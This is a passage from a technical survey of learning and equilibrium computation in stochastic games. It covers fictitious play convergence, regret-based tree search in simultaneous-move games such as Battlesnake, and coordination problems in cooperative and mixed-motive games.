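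They also consider players who don't know the payoffs or transition probabilities. These players update only the cell for the actions taken, using the payoff and next state they observe, and choose a random action with probability ε. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, then by the theorem a player could gain at most about 160,000ε by deviating. With 1% exploration this is 1,600, far more than the largest possible total payoff of 10. The bound shows that the error vanishes as ε goes to zero, but it is too loose to be useful at ordinary exploration rates.

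*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds for a finite amount of play when players use smooth responses and learn only from their own payoffs. Discounting matters for the results in this section. Sayin and colleagues cite an example with two players, two states and two actions per state in which one form of fictitious play fails to reach a stationary equilibrium when players care about their long-run average payoff.

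### Common payoffs and a single timescale

The zero-sum proof does not extend to common-payoff games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that these games can have several equilibrium values and that the contraction argument no longer applies.

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, proved convergence in common-payoff games another way. Their players keep ordinary averages of past actions at each state. After round n, they update every state's value by

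u(s) ← u(s) + (α_n/σ_n)(f_s(x) − u(s)),

where σ_n is the sum of the α's so far. If α_n is always 1, values and strategies both move by steps of about 1/n, which puts them on a single timescale. If α_n = 1/n, the value step is about 1/(n log n), and the values move more slowly than the strategies.

Both choices converge to the set of equilibria if every state remains reachable from every other, whatever the players do. When one player moves towards a best response, the shared payoff rises. Simultaneous moves can lower it, but only on the order of 1/n² per round. Because these losses have a finite total and the values are bounded, the values converge.

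The equilibrium need not be good. If the two cooks meet in one state of a longer game, and their choices there don't affect what happens next, they can collide every time, as before. The update still assigns each meeting a value of 0.5, because it uses the cooks' average strategies.

In zero-sum games, Baudin and Laraki prove only approximate convergence on a single timescale, with an error proportional to how fast the values change relative to the strategies. They remove the error by repeatedly halving α during play, each time after a calculated number of rounds. They give no convergence rate for common-payoff games.

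### Smooth responses when the rules are unknown

Baudin and Laraki, in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, extend the method to players who estimate transition probabilities from observed frequencies and average their noisy payoffs for each joint action. In one version, players draw actions from the softmax response to these estimates, so they keep trying every action. They still need to observe one another's actions.

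The value update becomes

u_i(s) ← u_i(s) + (β/(n + 1))(f̂_s(x) + h_i(x)/λ − u_i(s)),

where f̂_s uses the estimated rules and h_i is an entropy bonus. In common-payoff games, every player receives the same bonus, such as the sum of all their entropies. In zero-sum games, the bonuses are opposite, such as the difference between the two players' entropies.

In common-payoff games, the averages converge to equilibria of the game with these bonuses. In zero-sum games, they converge to approximate equilibria with an error of at most a constant times β. Both theorems again require every state to remain reachable, and neither gives a rate of convergence. The learned values also include the bonuses from all future rounds, whereas an equilibrium backup passes only expected payoffs up the tree, so a program that combines the two has to account for this difference.

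### When one player controls the next state

Sayin (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, allows immediate payoffs to be zero-sum in some states and common to all players in others, and players can have different discount factors. However, at each state, only one player's action can affect which state comes next.

Players divide the game into epochs of 1 round, then 2, then 3, and so on. They keep separate strategy and payoff estimates for each state and each number of rounds left in the epoch. The final round has fixed payoffs, so ordinary stochastic fictitious play converges there. The values used one round earlier then converge, followed by those used two rounds earlier, and so on.

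Because of the restriction on transitions, the known convergence theorems apply to every stage game. Suppose player 1 controls the next state. Player 2's future payoff then depends only on player 1's action, so it adds the same amount to all of player 2's options and doesn't change which is best. The proof can therefore replace this future payoff with one that makes the whole table zero-sum or common-payoff, without changing player 2's behaviour.

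For any fixed number of rounds before the end of an epoch, the strategies converge to a logit equilibrium of the corresponding finite game. The theorem requires a connected network of states and standard step sizes, and the common-payoff case also needs enough smoothing. The epochs make learning slow, since 1,000 final rounds require 500,500 rounds of play.

### A poker tournament with three players

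None of these theorems covers a three-player poker tournament. *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) studies the end of one with prizes of $50, $30 and $20. The players have 13,500 chips between them, and the forced bets are 300 and 600. Each player's only choices are to fold or to bet all their chips, before any shared cards appear.

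A state records each player's chips and position. With chips in multiples of 300, there are 946 states in which all three players remain. The cards are hidden during a hand, but the next hand uses a fresh deal, so only the chips and positions carry over.

The program has two nested loops. The inner loop runs fictitious play at every state, treating the current value estimates for later states as fixed payoffs. It stops when no player could gain more than a set tolerance in that hand by changing strategy. The outer loop replaces each state's value with the players' expected payoffs, then runs the inner loop again. The first estimates come from the Independent Chip Model, a rule of thumb that sets a player's chance of winning equal to their share of the chips. With a final tolerance of $0.001, the program stopped after 21 outer iterations, each lasting several hours.

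These future values change how players should bet. With equal stacks, if both opponents have bet everything, the player who posted the larger forced bet should call only 2.1% of the time in a tournament, compared with 19.7% in a single hand played for money. Folding in the tournament almost guarantees at least second place, because one of the opponents is probably about to be eliminated.

### Checking the answer afterwards

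Both loops can converge without reaching an equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information*, give a counterexample in which every unfinished state starts with an estimate of $100 per player, which is more than first prize. Players then fold almost every hand to keep the tournament going. The estimates stay at $100 and the program stops, although nobody ever collects a prize. Because there is no discounting, Shapley's contraction argument does not rule out this false solution.

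They therefore checked the program's answer by fixing two players' strategies and calculating the third player's best response over the whole tournament. No player could gain more than $0.049 from any starting position. This is close to an equilibrium, but the check allowed only strategies that fold or bet everything and did not consider collusion.

They also changed the outer loop to policy iteration, which calculates what the current strategies would earn if the players followed them to the end. In the counterexample, this replaces the estimates of $100 with $0. If the strategies from this version converge, they must form an equilibrium, but convergence has not been proved. In the tournament, this version was the first to bring the possible gain below $0.05, and the original method took almost three times as long. A third version, which used fictitious play in the outer loop and calculated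 best responses for the whole tournament in the inner loop, did not reach that target in 20 hours.

### A naval game with four players

Ganzfried, Laughlin and Morefield (2019), in *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games*, applied the nested method to a simulated confrontation between one blue ship and three red vessels that act independently. Each player has seven to ten actions, and every action adds to a running hostility total. The winning side receives 100 and the other side −100, but everyone receives −200 if hostility reaches 300 first.

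In experiments with 25 outer iterations, policy iteration closely approximated an equilibrium, but value iteration did not. With 1,000 rounds of fictitious play per stage game, the largest gain a player could get by deviating settled at about 0.25. With more rounds, it fell to about 0.01.

Progress was uneven even with 10,000 to 50,000 rounds per stage game. The possible gain rose above 20 at the sixth outer iteration, and in two runs it passed 25 at the thirteenth, so stopping at the wrong iteration could produce a poor strategy. Hostility always increases in this game, so the program could also have worked backward from the highest totals. Policy iteration is more useful when some actions leave hostility unchanged or reduce it, because the game can then return to earlier states.

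## What does equilibrium backup change in competitive games?

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium play protects a player from opponents who can predict their strategy. A search can find an equilibrium by solving a payoff table at every node, but many programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and uses a learning rule at each node to approach the equilibrium gradually. Some of these rules provably converge, while others can cycle. In tests on the game Battlesnake, a search that solved for logit equilibria, in which players favour better actions but still make mistakes, beat the sampling methods in two of three versions. A search that solved for exact Nash equilibria was among the two worst methods in the only version it was tested on.

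### Sampling instead of solving

Without pruning, an explicit search solves a table at every position down to its depth limit, even those that good players would never reach. Monte Carlo tree search follows one line of play at a time. In the version for simultaneous moves that Lisý and colleagues describe, each simulation has three steps:

1. Start at the root. At each node, every player chooses an action with a selection rule, using statistics from earlier simulations.
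2. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it and estimate its value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or with a neural network.
3. Pass the result back along the path and update the statistics at each node.

The program never solves a payoff table directly. It estimates a node's value by averaging the results of the simulations that passed through it, and this average approaches the equilibrium value only if the selection rule leads the players towards an equilibrium. When time runs out, the program usually draws its move from its average strategy at the root.

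Sampling lets the program search deeply along promising lines, stop at any time, and work without an evaluation function. However, the results are noisy, and they keep changing while the players at lower nodes are still learning.

### Decoupled UCT

The most popular selection rule comes from turn-based games. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", picks the action with the highest value of

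w_a/n_a + c√(ln N / n_a),

where w_a is the total payoff from action a, n_a is the number of times the player has chosen it, and N is the number of visits to the node. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the player has rarely tried. With c = √2, an action chosen in 10 of 100 visits gets a bonus of 0.96, and one chosen in 90 gets 0.32. AlphaZero uses a similar formula in which the bonus also depends on the network's probability for the action.

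In decoupled UCT, each player applies the UCT formula separately to their own actions. Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer showed in 2009 that this can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even in a game with only one simultaneous move. Mahlau and colleagues explain that the players choose independently and without randomness, so they can repeat the same combinations of actions forever.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose both players try heads first, then tails, and choose heads whenever the formula gives a tie. The matcher wins the first two rounds, so both actions average +1 for the matcher and −1 for the opponent. Both now face a tie and choose heads. Tails then has the larger bonus, so both choose tails, which brings back the tie.

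Each player shows heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, but the matcher wins every round. The search therefore backs up a value of +1 instead of 0, the same error as letting the matcher move second. Breaking ties at random disrupts this pattern, but Mahlau and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee convergence.

### EXP3 and regret matching

Two other rules choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on past results. EXP3, the exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation, chooses action a with probability

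σ(a) = (1 − γ)e^(ηw_a) / Σ_b e^(ηw_b) + γ/m,

where m is the number of actions, γ is the share of exploration and η = γ/m. After receiving payoff u from action a, the player adds u/σ(a) to w_a. Dividing by the probability corrects for the rounds in which the player chose something else. For example, if an action has probability 0.2 and pays 0.5, its total rises by 2.5 when the player chooses it, which averages 0.5 per round.

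Apart from the exploration, this is the softmax rule from stochastic fictitious play with a precision that rises over time. The estimated totals grow with the number of visits t, so the effective precision is γt/m, where m is the number of actions. With γ = 0.1 and four actions, it reaches 25 after 1,000 visits.

Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much more that action would have earned than the player's actual choices. If the totals for three actions are 6, 2 and −3, the player chooses them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly. Lisý and colleagues use the average result of each joint action to estimate what the other actions would have earned, so the program has to store a full table of these averages at each node. They also add a small amount of uniform exploration.

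### Hannan consistency

A rule is Hannan consistent if, against any opponent, its average regret eventually falls to zero or below. If x_i(s) is what action i would have earned in round s, and i(s) is the action the player chose, the average regret after t rounds is

r(t) = (1/t)[max over i of Σ_s x_i(s) − Σ_s x_i(s)(s)],

where the second sum is the player's actual total. A rule is ε-Hannan consistent if, with probability 1, the long-run limit of r(t) is at most ε. Decoupled UCT fails this test in the matching pennies example. The opponent loses 1 every round, but always playing heads would have averaged 0 against the matcher's choices, so the average regret is 1.

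EXP3 and regret matching pass the test for a small ε that depends on how much they explore. Exploring at a constant rate γ adds at most γ to the long-run regret. A rate that shrinks like 1/√t adds nothing in the limit, and the player still tries every action infinitely often.

In a single zero-sum table, the average strategies of two Hannan-consistent players approach equilibrium. In a tree, the payoffs at one node also depend on how the players at lower nodes are learning. Lisý and colleagues proved that the tree still converges if the players' learning rule keeps exploring every action and each node passes up the mean of its results rather than the latest one. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε-Hannan-consistent rule and a tree of depth D, the average strategies eventually form an equilibrium to within about 2D²ε. The proof starts with the lowest tables, whose mean payoffs settle near their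 true values. The tables above them then have nearly fixed entries, so the same argument applies one level up.

### Low regret at every node is not enough

Most programs pass the latest result up the tree instead of the mean. Kovařík and Lisý proved that Hannan consistency alone then doesn't guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In their example, the first player either stops and receives 0 or enters a matching pennies game, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The pennies game has a value of 1/2, so the first player should always enter.

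Suppose the first player instead repeats the sequence enter, stop, stop, enter, and that the results of the pennies game alternate between 1 and 0. The next pennies result stays the same until the first player enters again. The regret calculation therefore counts a waiting 0 several times:

| Visit to the root | First player's action | Payoff received | Payoff from entering on that visit |
|---|---|---|---|
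| 1 | Enter | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Enter | 0 | 0 |

The first player would earn 1/2 by always entering, but appears to have no regret because both payoff columns average 1/4. Neither player has any regret in the pennies game, because each chooses both sides equally often and wins half the time. Kovařík and Lisý turn these fixed sequences into Hannan-consistent rules by having the players check for deviations and switch to a safe rule if they detect one.

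Using the mean of the pennies results prevents this failure because the mean approaches 1/2 no matter how long each result is delayed. Kovařík and Lisý proved that a variant in which each node chooses actions using these means converges, with an eventual error of at most about 2D(D + 1)ε.

Kovařík and Lisý also proved that passing the latest result up the tree works if the selection rule has "unbiased payoff observations", meaning that weighting each result by how long it waits gives nearly the same average as counting each result once. The bound is then (12(2^D − 1) − 8D)ε. At depth 5 with ε = 0.01, the earlier bound is 0.6 and this one is 3.32, which is more than the whole range of payoffs. They could not prove that EXP3 and regret matching have unbiased payoff observations, but their experiments suggest that both do.

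### What the convergence experiments found

Lisý and colleagues compared the two ways of passing results up the tree on random games, using 100 games and 100 runs per setting. Regret matching approached an equilibrium with both, but it was slightly slower when passing up means, especially in deeper trees.

The hardest cases came from a search of all two-level games with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1. After a million simulations with 5% exploration, regret matching had an exploitability of 0.0119 in one of the hardest games and 0.0367 in the other. An optimal strategy mixed with 5% uniform play has exactly the same exploitability in each game, so the only remaining error came from exploration.

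The program can remove most of this error before choosing its move. It subtracts γ/m from each action's probability in the average strategy σ̄, then divides the result by 1 − γ. For example, with two actions and 10% exploration, a probability of 0.95 becomes 1. Kovařík and Lisý proved that this halves the limit on exploitability in a single table, from 2γ to γ, and found a large benefit in their experiments. Their test games included Goofspiel, the coin-bidding game Oshi-Zumo and Anti, which they adapted from a one-player problem that UCT is especially slow to solve.

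Removing exploration from the final strategy does not repair the values that exploration has already distorted. Kovařík and Lisý describe a one-player game where the player must continue correctly at every level to receive 1, but can leave earlier for slightly less. Exploration at later nodes makes continuing look worse than leaving, so the program leaves at once. With D levels and an exploration rate of γ, the loss is about Dγ/3, or 0.17 for ten levels and 5% exploration, and the correction does not reduce it.

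### Regret matching and UCT in pursuit games

A convergence proof does not establish which rule plays better when simulations are limited. Kumar and colleagues tried regret matching and decoupled UCT in the same program, which controls a team chasing one evader around a network. The team scores 1 if it catches the evader or prevents its escape until time runs out, and −1 if the evader escapes. The program runs up to 2,000 simulations per move and estimates leaf values from smaller games solved in advance.

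The table shows the team's average score against the evader path that is worst for the team. NSGZero is a tree search guided by a neural network, and MT-PSRO trains the team by repeatedly adding best responses to a collection of strategies.

| Map | Search with regret matching | Search with decoupled UCT | NSGZero | MT-PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard 7 × 7 grid | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Scotland Yard board, 200 points | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
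| Atlanta street network, 151 points | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Neither selection rule won on every map. In the worst-case test, both did much better than the two trained programs on the larger maps. NSGZero, one of the trained programs, had scored 0.98 and 1.00 on those maps against evaders that took a shortest path to an exit. Kumar and colleagues attribute the trained programs' lower worst-case scores to overfitting, because those programs had learned against shortest-path evaders. The worst-case test uses fixed paths, so an evader that reacts to the pursuers could lower the scores further.

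### The Battlesnake comparison

In Battlesnake, players steer snakes around a grid and try to survive. A snake dies if it hits a wall or a snake's body, and the longer snake survives a head-on collision. Food appears at random, and snakes must eat it to grow and avoid starving. Tron is a simpler version without food, in which every snake grows each turn.

Mahlau and colleagues trained versions of AlphaZero with six kinds of search. Three used Monte Carlo tree search with decoupled UCT, EXP3 or regret matching. A fourth used online outcome sampling, a regret-based method that updates one player at a time. The other two searched to a fixed depth and solved the payoff table at each node for either a Nash equilibrium or a logit equilibrium with precision 10.

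Each version was trained from five random seeds, for one day in Tron and two days in the games with food. The opponent was a Monte Carlo tree search with decoupled UCT and 2,000 iterations per move. It had no neural network and evaluated positions mainly by how much of the board each snake could reach first.

| Game | Best search | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Tron, two players | Regret matching and online outcome sampling | Nash backup and EXP3 did worst |
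| Battlesnake with food, two players | Logit backup, by a large margin | Nash backup and EXP3 not tested |
| Battlesnake with food, four players | Logit backup, narrowly | Decoupled UCT came a close second |

Mahlau and colleagues dropped Nash backup and EXP3 after Tron to save computing time. They conclude that fixed-depth search with logit backup is the best way to adapt AlphaZero to simultaneous games.

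The results support that choice for Battlesnake with food, but they don't show that the backup alone caused the improvement, because switching from sampling to logit backup also changes which positions the program searches. Only the comparison between Nash and logit backup keeps the form of search the same, and it covers only Tron. All the scores come from matches against one kind of opponent, so a version that scores well could still lose badly to an opponent trained to exploit it.

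The ranking also differs from what the convergence theorems might suggest. EXP3 did poorly in Tron despite having a convergence guarantee in zero-sum tables, and decoupled UCT nearly won the four-player game without one. The theorems describe what happens after unlimited simulations, but a program in training has to choose moves after a limited search. They also don't cover four players.

### Why exact equilibria can jump

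Mahlau and colleagues argue that exact Nash equilibria make poor training targets because small changes in the learned values can completely change the strategy. If two actions are equally good but the network values them at 0.50 and 0.51, an exact solver always chooses the second. If a little more training reverses the estimates, the solver always chooses the first, and the network has to learn the opposite move. With a softmax response of precision 10, the same reversal only raises the first action's probability from 0.475 to 0.525.

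In one experiment, AlphaZero with decoupled UCT was trained on a 5 × 5 Battlesnake board for 15 hours, and copies of the network were saved along the way. Each copy was then used to compute a Nash equilibrium and a logit equilibrium with precision 5 for a position in which moving up and moving right were equally good for one snake. The Nash probability of moving up swung between 0 and 1 during training, while the logit probability changed much less.

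This shows the problem in one position, chosen because it contained a tie. There was no test of whether the swings caused the poor results in Tron. Exact equilibria are also not always unstable. In the earlier 2 × 2 table with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1), changing the 3 to 3.1 only moves the equilibrium probability of row 1 from 0.333 to 0.328.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small change in the payoff table can make the equilibrium strategy jump, but it changes the game's value only slightly. Nash backup can therefore give the network steady value targets while the policy targets swing back and forth. With four players, the value can also jump if the solver switches to a different equilibrium.

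### Simultaneous AlphaZero

Becker and Sunberg's program, Simultaneous AlphaZero, uses regret matching at each node and a neural network to estimate leaf values. It is for two-player zero-sum games with no chance events during play. The program also learns to predict the average regrets and strategies that a search would produce in each state. Regret matching then starts from these predictions (a warm start) instead of from zero.

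Their first theorem shows when a warm start helps. Suppose the predictions come from T₁ rounds on an earlier version of the table, the solver gives those rounds weight w, and it then runs T₂ new rounds. The weighted average regret is at most

Δ√m / √(wT₁ + T₂) + wT₁(2δ_u + δ_R) / (wT₁ + T₂),

where m is the number of actions, Δ is the range of payoffs, δ_u is the largest change in any payoff since the earlier table, and δ_R is the largest error in the predicted regrets. The theorem also limits how large the starting regrets can be.

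For example, with three actions, payoffs from −1 to 1, and 64 new rounds, the bound is 0.433 without a warm start. Adding 64 earlier rounds at full weight lowers it to 0.306 if the predictions are perfect and the payoffs haven't changed. The benefit disappears once 2δ_u + δ_R exceeds about 0.25. As the number of new rounds grows, both terms go to zero, so even a bad warm start cannot prevent convergence.

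A second theorem covers repeated training. After K rounds, the average error in the learned values is at most

ρ^K e₀ + (1 − ρ^K)/(1 − ρ) × (e_search + e_fit),

where e₀ is the starting error, ρ is the factor by which each training round shrinks the previous error, and the other two terms are the errors from searching and from fitting the network. If ρ is 0.8, the error that remains after long training can be up to five times the error added in one round. The theorem assumes that training positions come from a fixed distribution. The program that Becker and Sunberg tested generates positions by playing against itself, so the guarantee does not cover it.

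### Results in pursuit and satellite tracking

Becker and Sunberg first tested the warm start in a game of tag between two simulated cars, in which an attacker tries to reach a goal and a defender tries to intercept it. Each car can steer left, right or straight ahead. In searches five moves deep, 64 rounds without the warm start left an average Nash gap of 0.251. Starting from exact regrets and strategies reduced the gap to 0.150, but computing those took 64 earlier rounds, which the comparison does not count as search time. With accurate leaf values, the warm start still helped when the regrets and strategies were off by up to 0.1, but it made results worse when they were off by 0.2.

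Three versions of the program then played each other in tag and in a satellite game. In the satellite game, an observer tries to keep a target in view while the target tries to hide behind the Earth or in its shadow. The score is the observer's signal-to-noise ratio. Each program ran 50 simulations per move and played both roles, with 1,000 games for each assignment of roles. The table gives the first program's average advantage.

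| Comparison | Tag | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values against unguided search | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| Learned values and warm start against unguided search | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| Learned values and warm start against learned values alone | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The standard errors are about 0.01 in tag and 0.3 in the satellite game. Learned values account for almost all of the improvement in tag, while the warm start matters more in the satellite game. The warm start helped only with a small weight of 0.025, which makes 1,000 earlier rounds count as 25. Larger weights made the program rely too much on inaccurate predictions.

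The satellite averages combine two roles, and guidance improved play only for the target. An unguided observer scored 14.63 against an unguided target, but only 8.47 against a target with learned values, so the values helped the target hide. Giving learned values only to the observer also lowered its score, to 11.42. An observer with both learned values and a warm start scored 13.97, close to the unguided result. The full program's advantage over unguided search therefore came from playing the target better. Becker and Sunberg used only one trained model of each kind, so another training run could give different results.

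### Low exploitability and weak opponents

The price of an unexploitable strategy is that the player may miss easy profits. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 90% of the time:

| Matcher's probability of heads | Average payoff against this opponent | Average payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 |

The equilibrium strategy gains nothing from the opponent's mistake. Choosing heads more often increases both the potential gain and the risk, which are small for a slight shift and largest when the player always chooses heads.

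Equilibrium play profits from some mistakes. If the opponent in matching pennies had a third action that always lost, the matcher would win whenever the opponent chose it, without changing strategy. This helps explain why Littman's minimax-Q policies almost always beat a random player at soccer. Equilibrium play misses profit against opponents who use reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. Bošanský and colleagues found that players rarely need to randomise in five-card Goofspiel, so such mistakes matter less there than in matching pennies.

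In Battlesnake, Mahlau and colleagues found that a program that adjusted to its opponents' mistakes generally had the largest advantage over AlphaZero with logit backup against weak opponents, and almost none against strong ones. Low exploitability matters most when opponents can study a program or play it repeatedly, because they then have time to find and use its weaknesses.

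## What does equilibrium backup change in cooperative and mixed-motive games?

In a cooperative game, an equilibrium backup can undervalue a position, because the solver may settle on an equilibrium worse than the best one. Backing up the value of the best joint action instead is right for a team that can agree on its choice, but risky with an unfamiliar partner. In a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly conflict, a position can have several equilibria that favour different players, so the backed-up values depend on how the solver chooses among them.

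### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied how two learners with a shared payoff come to coordinate. In their climbing game, both players receive the number in the cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best cell in a common-payoff table is always a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can improve on the maximum. Here that cell is worth 11, but row 2 and column 2 also form an equilibrium, worth 7. In a third equilibrium, worth 3.44, each player chooses their first action with probability 5/16 and their third action otherwise.

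Suppose a solver runs fictitious play, and each player starts as if they had seen the other choose every action once. Columns 1, 2 and 3 then average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so the column player picks column 3. The row player picks row 3 for the same reason. If players keep their current action in a tie, play continues like this:

| Rounds | Row and column played | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | 3, 3 | 5 |
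| 24–173 | 2, 3 | 6 |
| 174 onwards | 2, 2 | 7 |

The players never reach the payoff of 11, because the risk of a payoff of −30 keeps both of them away from their first action. A solver that stops after 100 rounds passes a value of only 5.77 up to the parent node. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment, who chose actions by a softmax rule with rising precision, also climbed from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there.

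Now suppose that one step earlier the team can either enter this node or take a certain 8. The backup determines the choice:

| Backup | Value of the node | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint action | 11 | Enter |
| Support enumeration, trying actions in the order shown | 11 | Enter |
| Support enumeration, trying them in reverse order | 7 | Take 8 |
| Fictitious play from uniform beliefs | 7 | Take 8 |
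| Stochastic fictitious play from uniform play, precision 1 | 6.70 | Take 8 |
| Uniform random play | −3.44 | Take 8 |

### When caution is wise

If one program controls both players, it can choose row 1 and column 1, so taking the 8 wastes 3 points. The same is true of two programs that have agreed to use the best cell and break ties the same way. Such a team gains nothing from an equilibrium solver, since the search has already built the table and can read off the maximum.

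Suppose instead that the partner is unfamiliar and chooses their first action with probability p and their second otherwise. A player who enters and tries for 11 expects 41p − 30, which exceeds 8 only if p is above 38/41, or about 93%. But if the pair would always end up at either 11 or 7, entering is better whenever the chance of 11 exceeds 1/4. The right value for the node therefore depends on how the players coordinate and what happens when they fail.

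In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) proposed including the players' method of coordination in the state. The search can then calculate whether a coordination problem is worth entering. For example, suppose the two cooks from earlier meet repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.9. They choose sides at random until they first pass safely, then repeat those choices forever. Once they have coordinated, the future is worth 10. Before that, its value V satisfies V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9V, so V is 9.09. A backup that assumes random play at every meeting gives only 5, so the search would wrongly choose a certain 6 instead.

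Players can also coordinate by communicating, but communication uses resources. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (Probine, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for teams of robots, whose behaviour can range from individually optimal actions to joint optimisation. In the climbing game with a safe branch worth 8, an agreement to play for 11 adds at most 3 points, so the team should not give up more than 3 points to reach one.

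Claus and Boutilier also tried making learners more optimistic. Their penalty game gives each player 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty. Every other combination gives 0. When players start with uniform beliefs, fictitious play leads them to the outcome worth 2 whenever the penalty is worse than −8.

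With a penalty of −10, learners that judged each action by its best possible result did poorly, because they could not predict which of the outcomes worth 10 their partner would try for. Learners that also considered how likely the partner was to match them reached a payoff of 10 every time. These preliminary experiments on one small game suggest that optimistic learners do better when they also model their partner.

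### Nodes without a single value

When interests conflict, even players who can agree may want different equilibria. Suppose two boats share a lake, and each fishes lightly or heavily. The first boat's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Second boat light | Second boat heavy |
|---|---|---|
| First boat light | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First boat heavy | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one boat fishes heavily and the other lightly, and a mixed one, in which each fishes heavily a third of the time. The boats can do better with a correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws a joint action and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying.

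The referee tells both boats' crews to fish lightly half the time. Otherwise it tells one crew to fish heavily and the other lightly, with each crew getting the "heavy" instruction a quarter of the time. A crew told "light" knows that the other will fish lightly with probability 2/3. Both of its actions earn 4.67 on average, so it has no reason to disobey. A crew told "heavy" knows the other will fish lightly, so it obeys too.

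| Solution | First boat's value | Second boat's value |
|---|---|---|
| First boat heavy, second light | 7 | 2 |
| First boat light, second heavy | 2 | 7 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 5.25 | 5.25 |

If the first boat could earn a guaranteed 5 elsewhere, it would come to the lake under the first and last solutions but not under the other two. Fictitious play from identical starting beliefs leads to the mixed equilibrium and passes a value of 4.67 for each boat to the parent node. But in the simulation, the boats always make the same choice as each other and average only 4.

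A node's value can fall when its payoffs rise. Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*, find that policies that increase everyone's payoffs can reduce welfare. Suppose two players at a node each receive 10 if both take a risk, 8 if both play safe, and 0 if they choose differently. From uniform beliefs, taking the risk averages 5 and playing safe averages 4, so fictitious play settles on both taking the risk, and the node's value is 10 for each player. If a player who plays safe alone receives 7 instead of 0, playing safe averages 7.5, so both play safe and the value falls to 8. Raising payoffs never lowers the value under a maximising backup, or under a zero-sum equilibrium backup for the player whose payoffs rise.

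### Friend-or-foe, Nash-Q and correlated-Q

Several learning algorithms extend minimax-Q beyond zero-sum games. They all store values for joint actions and update them from experience, but they calculate the value of the next state differently.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced an algorithm in which the learner must know whether the other player is a friend or a foe. The algorithm uses the value of the learner's own best cell if the other player is a friend, and the minimax value if it is a foe. Both rules are contractions, so the values always converge, but they may not be the values of an equilibrium. On the lake, the friend rule gives each boat 7, although no cell gives 7 to both, and the foe rule gives each boat 2.

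Nash-Q (Hu and Wellman, 2003, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*) backs up the players' payoffs at a Nash equilibrium of the current table. The convergence proof requires every table that arises during learning to have either a joint action that is best for everyone or an equilibrium where each player would benefit if another deviated. The lake has neither property. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gives a counterexample to a lemma in an earlier version of the proof, along with stronger assumptions that repair it.

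These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Hu and Wellman tested two grid games that violated them. Learning converged consistently in the first game but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three different sets of equilibrium values.

Correlated-Q uses a correlated equilibrium, which linear programming can find efficiently for a given payoff table. The designer still has to choose which equilibrium to use, such as the one with the highest total payoff or the one that is best for the worst-off player. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved that certain versions converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum and common-payoff games. They found that correlated-Q also learned equilibria in a standard set of test games, but they did not prove convergence for general-sum games.

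### Values that do not determine a policy

A better selection rule cannot solve every problem. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a game with two states and a discount factor of 0.75, in which only one player has a choice at a time. Each cell gives player 1's reward, player 2's reward and the next state.

| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
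| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0; stay in state 1 | 0, 3; go to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1; stay in state 2 | 0, 0; go to state 1 |

If the players' strategies depend only on the current state, the game has one equilibrium. Player 1 sends with probability 2/3, and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1, so player 1's action values don't determine the probability of sending. It has to be 2/3 because of player 2's decision in state 2. In state 1, player 2 expects 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends. Sending with probability 2/3 makes the average 5.33, which leaves player 2 indifferent in state 2.

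Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game in a class that includes this one, there is another game with the same action values but a different equilibrium. A rule that uses only those values therefore cannot find the right policy for both games. They suggest that also storing state values might avoid the problem.
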